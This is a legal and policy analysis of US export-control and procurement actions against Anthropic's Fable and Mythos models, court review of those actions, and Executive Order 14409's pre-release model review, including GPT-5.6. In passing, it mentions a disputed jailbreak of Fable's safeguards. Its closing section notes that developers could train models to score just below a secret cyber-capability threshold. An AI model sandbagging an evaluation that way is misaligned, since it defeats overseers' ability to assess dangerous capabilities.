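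Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code. A determined engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison works well for users inside the country but less well for users abroad, since sending object code overseas is an export. However, distillation takes so many questions that it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on asking a single question.

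The government has a better argument based on the model's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something the EAR cover, such as software for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote a foreign customer working instructions for building such software, Anthropic would have sent that information to a foreign person, and the government would not need to stretch the word "release". Anthropic could not rely on the cloud opinions, because they do not cover a provider that exports controlled technology.

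But Lutnick restricted the models, not a class of answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help someone build. As Harvard Law Review notes, answers the model has not yet written look like the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release. On its own, this argument also doesn't explain why a foreigner could not ask Fable for something unrelated to controlled items, such as a soup recipe.

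Rozenshtein argues that to justify the blanket ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends partly on the factual dispute over Amazon's jailbreak, where the public evidence favors Anthropic.

Some lawyers think officials were entitled to act before settling that dispute. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) describes the letter as the conservative choice, which was to stop the deemed export first and judge the technical merits later. Hoefer makes the related point that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. ECRA also supports the letter's aim, since its stated purposes include preventing the use of items in deliberate attacks on critical infrastructure.

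These are good reasons for the government to have the power to act quickly, but they do not show that Congress gave it that power over remote use. Loveless assumes there was a deemed export to stop, which is the point in dispute.

### A military-intelligence rule applied to everyone

Even if access is an export, Commerce needs a provision that lets it require a license. The letter cited section 744.22(b), which covers "specific exports" that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries.

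The terms "military-intelligence user" and "military-intelligence use" are both narrow. BIS defines a military-intelligence user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces or national guard. Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department both qualify. Other government intelligence agencies fall under a different section. A military-intelligence use has to involve listed military equipment, for example by developing, operating or repairing it to support one of these organizations. Breaking into a bank with code that Fable wrote would not obviously qualify. So the government's better argument is that the GRU or a similar organization might get access to the models.

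Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provided a public factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm found no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person because of such a risk, regardless of country or use.

Commerce has a serious argument for covering anonymous customers outside Russia and the other named countries. A Russian military intelligence officer could open an account from Lisbon under a false name, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check. A ban limited to the named countries would have been easy to get around, and the rule expressly covers the risk of diversion.

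The argument is much less convincing for Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick exempted them on June 26, but he kept the first letter's theory that access is an export Commerce can permit or forbid. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the second letter's exemption as "including deemed exports and reexports".

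Another provision would have avoided the question of what counts as an export. ECRA lets the President control Americans' activities that relate to specific foreign military intelligence services, and a letter under section 744.6(c) of the EAR does not require a controlled item. Commerce could have used such a letter to keep Anthropic from serving the GRU. But it would have struggled to use one to cut off a hospital in Osaka, so this provision would not have solved the problem of applying a restriction to everyone.

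### What the emerging-technology provision requires

The letter also relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets the Secretary of Commerce impose interim controls by informing a person that an export needs a license. The June letter seems to fit that description, but the U.S. Code applies these controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out a process for identifying it.

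The President leads a process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that other controls do not already cover. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.

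A letter can therefore save the time it takes to write a regulation, but the agencies must still identify the technology. The government does not appear to have pointed to any decision that identified Fable, Mythos or similar models. House members asked about this in June. Kessler later testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. That fairly describes section 744.22(b), but under section 4817 a letter can skip the review only if the agencies have already identified the technology.

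Section 4817(b)(2) governs how strict a control should be. The Secretary "may" set the level of control, including a license requirement, in coordination with Defense, State and other agencies "as appropriate". In doing so, the Secretary "shall" consider the lists of countries to which the United States restricts exports and the technology's potential uses and users. At a minimum, the Secretary must require a license for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

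These requirements very likely apply to interim letters. They govern the level of control under paragraph (1), which includes interim controls, and Congress wrote no exception for those controls. Commerce could argue that "may" and "as appropriate" make coordination with other departments flexible, but it would have more trouble avoiding the duty to consider countries and users.

That duty isn't very demanding, because the Secretary could consider the differences between countries and still decide on a worldwide control. But a letter that treats Britain and North Korea alike needs an explanation, and Commerce has not published one.

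Section 4817 does not let the Secretary control anything described in section 1702(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. Section 1702(b) protects "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review describes this protection as a limit that the EAR lack. That may be right for section 744.22, but Congress included the limit in section 4817, which Lutnick also cited. A customer suing over the letter argues that Fable and its answers are informational materials. This argument is stronger for the answers, which are mostly text, than for the weights.

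### A bill in Congress and a new rule on chips

Commerce may have more room to control remote access to a model under the statute, ECRA, than under its own regulations, the EAR. ECRA's definition of an export begins with "includes", so Congress may not have meant the list that follows to be complete, whereas the EAR's definition begins with "means". Commerce could try to add remote access to the EAR's definition, but it had not done so when it sent the letter.

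The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it was still pending at the end of June and does not appear to have become law since. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power today. The bill is only weak evidence that BIS lacks the power, because legislators also write bills to remove doubt, and a House vote in 2026 is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018. If the bill became law, it would settle whether Commerce can control access, but a worldwide letter based on a military-intelligence rule would still be open to challenge.

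Sanctions law already goes further than export law on this point. The Treasury's Russia sanctions cover some cloud services, because IEEPA applies to transactions as well as exports. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce probably cannot adopt this broader reading, because its own power comes from a different statute.

On November 15, BIS announced an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect four days later while the public could still comment. BIS (2026) described the rule's subject as access to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", using the administration's new term for AI, so the rule does not appear to settle whether export-control law reaches access to a model.

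The rule's main license requirement covers advanced chips and servers, along with related software and technology, when the exporter knows that a data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other places, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that work together as one system count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them.

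The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If an overseas data center later starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company, whoever makes the change needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so had 90 days to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

The rule reaches the rental of computing power, which is a service, through controls on the hardware. It does not make access to an AI model an export, and it removes the control-list entry for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

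Nothing has changed for a French company that uses Fable on an American server. The rule is less clear for an overseas data center that runs an American model for Chinese companies, because it covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power. The operator would have to work out whether answering those companies' prompts counts as access, and whether it adds up to enough computing power to cross the threshold.

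The rule gives the June letter little support. When BIS wrote a general rule about remote access, it specified the hardware, the customers' countries and an amount of computing power, and it did not change the definition of an export. But BIS has not conceded that it lacked authority before the rule. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and Morrison Foerster says the rule contains contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access to chips.

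## Can a company challenge such an order in court?

A company can sue over an is-informed letter, but only on narrow grounds, and a ruling would probably come too late to save a product launch. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a company can claim only that officials plainly exceeded their legal power or violated the Constitution.

No company that received an is-informed letter appears to have sued over it. The closest case is a challenge to the June letter by Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed a week before Commerce withdrew the letter. Anthropic has been fighting the Pentagon in court since March over a different kind of order, under laws that allow fuller review, and two courts have reached opposite results.

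### What Congress took away

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law. It requires agencies to take public comments on most new rules, and it lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, lacks evidence or misreads the law. The agency must give the court its record of the decision, so the judge can compare the stated reasons with what officials knew at the time.

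Section 4821 exempts "functions exercised under" ECRA from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge therefore can't review whether an is-informed letter was reasonable or supported by enough evidence, and Commerce doesn't have to produce a record for the court to check.

The exemption also changes the argument over whether access to a model is an export. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. Anthropic would ordinarily win if it had the better reading of ECRA, but under section 4821 Commerce can win with the worse reading as long as that reading isn't plainly wrong.

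A company might reply that section 4821 protects only functions exercised under ECRA, which would exclude an order that ECRA does not authorize. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, made a similar argument about one of the Pentagon's supply-chain laws, which bars review of certain actions taken "under such authority". Judges may resist this reading of section 4821, because a lawyer could rephrase almost any claim of legal error as a claim that ECRA did not authorize the order.

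The company could also ignore the letter and raise its arguments as a defense when the government tried to punish it. ECRA provides for a formal hearing before a civil penalty, and a criminal defendant gets a trial. But a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would want to challenge a letter this way.

### Plainly beyond the agency's power

In ultra vires review, a court decides only whether an agency plainly exceeded its legal power. The leading export-control case is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies.

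Changji Esquel spins cotton yarn in Xinjiang, China. In July 2020 BIS put it on the Entity List, a published list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods, because of alleged forced labor of Muslim minorities. The company denied the allegation and sued. It argued that ECRA requires Commerce to list foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy, but ties that duty to a set of concerns, such as weapons, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, that does not include human rights.

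The D.C. Circuit's test for an ultra vires claim has three parts. Any bar on court review must be implied rather than express, the company must have no other way to get its claim reviewed, and the agency must have plainly exceeded its powers by violating a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Changji Esquel could not show such a violation. ECRA lists protecting human rights among its purposes a few lines after the passage the company relied on, and it lets the Secretary take other necessary steps that no law prohibits. The court upheld a trial judge's refusal to suspend the listing.

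FedEx lost a similar case in the same court that year, so American companies do no better than Chinese ones under this test. FedEx had argued that Commerce exceeded its powers by holding delivery companies liable for shipments they did not know were illegal.

The Supreme Court has since made ultra vires claims even harder. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), it repeated an older description of such a claim as a "Hail Mary pass" and said that it is unavailable when Congress has closed off all other forms of review. Section 4821 mentions only the APA, so it probably does not close off all other review, but the government could now argue that it does.

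Anthropic's best arguments against the June letter would be much weaker under this test. An ultra vires claim needs a clear prohibition in the statute, but the argument that access is not an export rests largely on the EAR's definition of an export and on BIS's old advice to cloud companies. Section 4817 of ECRA gives Anthropic a stronger argument, because it covers only technology that agencies have already identified and forbids controls on informational materials. However, Lutnick cited two authorities in the letter, and a judge who rejected one could uphold the letter under the other.

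### A right to see the evidence

Courts are more likely to hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing such claims, and section 4821 does not mention them.

The most useful precedent for a company that hasn't seen the government's evidence is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and in September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the process behind it. Because Ralls owned the projects, due process required the government to tell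 it about the action, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond.

The June letter looks vulnerable by that standard, because Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. But the government could argue that lost exports may not count as lost property, since the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could respond that it also lost its American sales, although the letter did not formally forbid them. The government could also argue that the matter was urgent and that two weeks of talks gave Anthropic a chance to respond.

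Even a clear win would have limited value. The court in *Ralls* ordered a fairer process but did not give Ralls its wind farms back, and the company settled with the government in 2015. An AI developer that won on this ground would get to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but officials could then issue the same order again.

### Is a model speech?

Export controls on encryption produced the other line of constitutional cases. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export license. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that source code is speech because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. The panel struck down the licensing rules because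 they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and allowed no meaningful court review.

All three criticisms apply fairly well to is-informed letters. But *Bernstein* is not binding, because the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could rule again.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding precedent in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states. Peter Junger, a law professor, could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code without a license, but needed one to post the same code online. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may have legitimate reasons to regulate what the code does. It sent the case back to the trial court because the export rules had changed.

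An AI developer would struggle to extend these cases to a model's weights. The *Bernstein* panel limited its reasoning to source code, which people write and read, and nobody can read weights. The developer would have a stronger argument about the model's answers, since its users have some right to receive information. Commerce would respond that it was restricting a hacking tool, not the ideas in Fable's answers. That response is much more convincing for exploit code than for the rest of what Fable's users asked about.

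### Why the recipients have not sued

BIS has been sending is-informed letters since the 1990s, and secrecy is the weakest explanation for the lack of lawsuits over them. BIS does not publish the letters, but a company that sued would normally reveal its letter in the complaint. Secrecy may still hide disputes that ended before anyone sued.

A company may also be reluctant to sue an agency whose licenses it will need next year. This is plausible for a chip maker with hundreds of license applications, but executives seldom admit to such fears, so it is unclear how much they matter. Companies may also avoid suing because they expect to lose, or because they can usually negotiate a solution sooner than a court would rule.

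Anthropic's behavior in 2026 helps distinguish between these explanations. The company filed two lawsuits on March 9, five days after the Pentagon formally notified it that it was a supply-chain risk. It did not sue over the June letter. When a customer did, Anthropic told reporters it was "grateful to the administration", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, a Bloomberg report.

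Fear of angering the administration cannot be the only reason Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, because it was already suing the administration. Congress had provided for court review of the Pentagon's designations but had removed most review of export controls, and by June Anthropic was in talks that had some chance of success. The low odds of winning in court and the prospect of a faster resolution through talks seem to explain its choice best, though one company is limited evidence.

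### The customer that did sue

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers that is built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued Lutnick and other defendants in federal court in Washington.

Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, the APA and the sanctions law IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable. It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case. The complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

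No ruling in Legion's case appears to have been reported since Commerce withdrew the letter. The withdrawal may have made the case moot, since federal courts decide only live disputes. Legion could rely on an exception that applies when a defendant stops doing something but remains free to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it and said it had no current grounds to put him back. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to restore the license requirement, which helps Legion. But the government could argue that it withdrew the letter because the safeguards had improved, and that any new letter would respond to new facts.

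Another exception covers disputes that are too short for a court to resolve and likely to recur between the same parties. The June letter lasted only 18 days. Legion would still have to show that it could reasonably expect to lose access again, and Anthropic faces the threat of another letter more directly than any one customer does.

If the case survives, section 4821 will be an obstacle to Legion's APA claim. Legion's other argument is more interesting because a ruling on whether a model's answers count as informational materials would matter to every developer. A judge who finds the case moot won't reach that question.

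### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a contract. US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

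On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that he threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

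The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws that protect government computer systems from sabotage. Anthropic had to challenge them separately because Congress requires all challenges under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the other case concerned a different statute.

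Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Gellis and Masnick (2026) report in *supply chain risk* that she issued a permanent injunction and vacated the Pentagon's action. On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the government under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion.

| Issue | California district court | D.C. Circuit panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
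| Whether Anthropic fit the definition | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice and a chance to respond | Due before the designation | Could come afterward |

The different definitions explain part of the split. The narrower law refers to an "adversary" who "subverts" a system, which sounds like a foreign spy, while the 2018 definition covers "any person" who could "manipulate" a product, even openly. Katsas wrote that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He added that the panel had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

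Lin also reviewed more government actions than the D.C. Circuit, which considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Her case included Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors. The law Hegseth used gave him no power over other agencies' purchases, or over contractors whose work had nothing to do with sensitive systems.

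The two courts disagreed, though, about the government's motive. Lin relied on what officials had said and done. They had publicly attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and considered treating the company as essential to national security days before they called it a threat. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation, an under secretary emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later sought to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

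Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason reproduced in *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. Officials acted only when the company rejected their term.

The timeline suggests that the refusal set off the dispute. It explains less well why the Pentagon tried to stop its contractors from buying anything from Anthropic when it could have bought from another company itself. Lin's explanation fits that ban better, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the ban.

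Judge Henderson, who also wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other words in the definition, and concluded that it covers deliberate, deceptive acts but not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### What fuller review changed

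In the California case, the Pentagon had to produce its evidence under ordinary Administrative Procedure Act review. Its entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation. Once Anthropic showed that it could not access or change a model after delivery, the government backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

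Nobody has been able to test the June letter this way. Commerce has not published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned to Congress, and section 4821 prevents an ordinary APA suit from forcing it to. A constitutional claim might get some of the evidence into court, but the company would first have to persuade a judge that the claim was plausible.

The California ruling also suggests that an ultra vires claim could fail even before a judge who sides with the company on other grounds. Lin called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" and ruled for Anthropic on its free speech, due process and APA claims, but rejected its claim that the government had acted ultra vires by violating the separation of powers. That claim had nothing to do with export law, however.

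The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) is more discouraging, because the government won despite stricter rules than those for an is-informed letter. The 2018 law requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and it normally requires notice before the decision. According to the ruling, an agency may delay notice for urgent national security reasons. The panel accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" without a detailed study of alternatives. It also held that any mistake about advance notice was harmless, because the Pentagon had later sent Anthropic its reasons, considered the company's reply and rejected it. The ruling would make a claim like Ralls's harder to win against an urgent export order.

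Retaliation may be the most promising claim against a future letter, since section 4821 probably does not block it, but the company would have to prove motive. Lin had plenty of evidence of motive in Trump's and Hegseth's public posts. Lutnick, by contrast, cited national security in his letter, and Sacks publicly denied any link to the earlier disputes. If officials could also show that a company had refused a request to withdraw its model, a judge who followed Katsas would probably treat that refusal as the cause of the letter.

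### A decision still under challenge

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same panel or all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements about the law point to different threats.

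As of November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Full-court rehearings are rare, but the dissent and the conflict over motive make this case a stronger candidate than most.

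Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) agrees with Judge Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but argues that she gave too little weight to the military's need for a dependable supplier.

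### How quickly a court can act

Only preliminary relief could have mattered in June. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had sued the day after the June letter arrived and a judge had acted just as fast, an injunction would have come on June 30, the day Commerce withdrew the letter.

The company might not have won emergency relief at all. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to deny Anthropic's emergency request against the Pentagon. As Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, the judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. A judge might weigh the harms the same way in a case about a suspected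 cyberweapon, although a worldwide shutdown also harms customers, as Legion's complaint showed.

Final rulings took much longer. Lin issued one less than six months after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days even on an expedited schedule. Ralls waited almost two years for its ruling, and Changji Esquel lost its appeal two years after its listing. By then, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model it was suing over.

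Courts are therefore a weak check on a letter that lasts a few weeks, unless a judge is willing to suspend it on an incomplete record. They could do more about an order that stays in force for months, especially if the company has evidence of retaliation or officials refuse to show the company even their unclassified evidence. When a model is already offline, both the company and Commerce know that negotiating will usually be faster than going to court.

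## How does the United States now review new models case by case?

The US government reviews powerful new AI models through a voluntary process that President Trump created in Executive Order 14409, and through direct requests to individual developers. Some requests have gone further than the order, which does not make any company wait for permission. In June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, let officials approve the first customers for its GPT-5.6 model one at a time.

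Trump signed the order on June 2, ten days before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. The letter did not rely on the order, but it showed other developers what might happen if they refused officials' requests.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Most of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is about defending computer systems against hackers. Section 3, which covers new models, takes up less than a page.

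Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold on that test. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model", which means it falls under the review process.

The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the White House science adviser and the head of CISA. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products. The Commerce Secretary helps design the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult the Secretary about the threshold. That is odd, because Commerce runs the Center for AI Standards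 and Innovation, the government's main group for testing models with developers.

The test for whether a model qualifies is secret, so developers cannot treat the threshold as a fixed criterion. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies, and the agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate". The think tank IAPS pointed out that the order did not settle how officials would decide which systems qualify. A secret threshold could still keep officials from treating two similar models differently, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

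The test also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process.

Once a model qualifies, its developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a limited release to those partners is expected to come before a public one. The order sets no maximum length for that stage, so the wait before a public launch could exceed 30 days.

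The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let organizations that run critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses first, much as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos in April. In the order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and a later clause preserves the authority that agencies already have by law, so Commerce can still send is-informed letters.

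The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. If officials wanted to keep testing a model after 30 days, the developer could not sue under the order to stop them. It could only release the model anyway, without knowing how officials would respond.

An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government longer to test models, up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. In a smaller change, BGR notes, the final order has the agencies go through the Commerce Secretary instead of consulting the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Commerce. Trump planned to sign the earlier draft in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly because several prominent technology executives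 objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the order's process existed. OpenAI was ready to launch in June, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agencies had until August 1 to define a covered frontier model.

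OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. A source told Axios that this cooperation began before Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

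The source said that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, which is a comparison with a competitor's product rather than a test score. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the model's three versions, and concluded that it was better at helping people find and fix software flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. OpenAI also concluded that Sol did not reach "critical", the highest level in its safety framework. Both judgments could be right, since a model could match Mythos without reaching that level. No public rule established which judgment should determine how OpenAI could launch the model.

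Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a memo reported by The Information. The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. It covered all three versions, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model.

OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. OpenAI accepted the process as the best way to release the model broadly within weeks.

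During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. Altman said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were involved, and that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve (Quartz, 2026). He said the company made "many changes" as a result (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The details of those changes do not appear to be public, so it is hard to judge how much the review improved the model's safety.

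GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

The review resembled the order's process in outline but differed in some important details:

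| Step | Under Executive Order 14409 | For GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a model needs review | A classified test, with a threshold that the NSA's director sets | A request from two White House offices, because of "Mythos-like" capability |
| Government access before the limited release | Up to 30 days | About a month of previews |
| Choosing the first users | The developer and the government together | The government approved each customer |
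| Time from limited to public release | No maximum | 13 days |

The biggest difference is that officials approved the customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* described this as a move from voluntary review to "a government-managed access list". Under the order, a developer could in principle include a hospital chain or a bank over officials' objections, but OpenAI does not seem to have had that option.

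The arrangement may have outlasted the GPT-5.6 preview. In July a source told CNBC that the government would from then on have to approve developers' lists of early-access partners, as part of Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and told CNBC that participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The source's claim, though, was about which companies get access before a release.

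### The August framework

The order also told the agencies to work with developers on a voluntary framework setting out how a company would submit a model and how the government would protect it. That protection matters to developers because an unreleased model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and each additional person with access could leak or steal it.

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was "complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, White House staff went over the framework with companies that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. Officials told the companies the government would not publish it.

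Little is known about the framework's terms. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it would likely include the rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property that the order calls for. Officials said at the meeting that they would review only "closed" models, according to the press report summarized in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one.

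The order does not require the government to publish the framework, and it requires the test of cyber capability to be classified. Classifying the test makes sense because attackers could learn from a published version which abilities worry the NSA, and developers could use it to train models to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't extend to the rest of the framework, since a deadline for officials to respond, or a rule on who may handle a company's model, would be of little use to a hacker.

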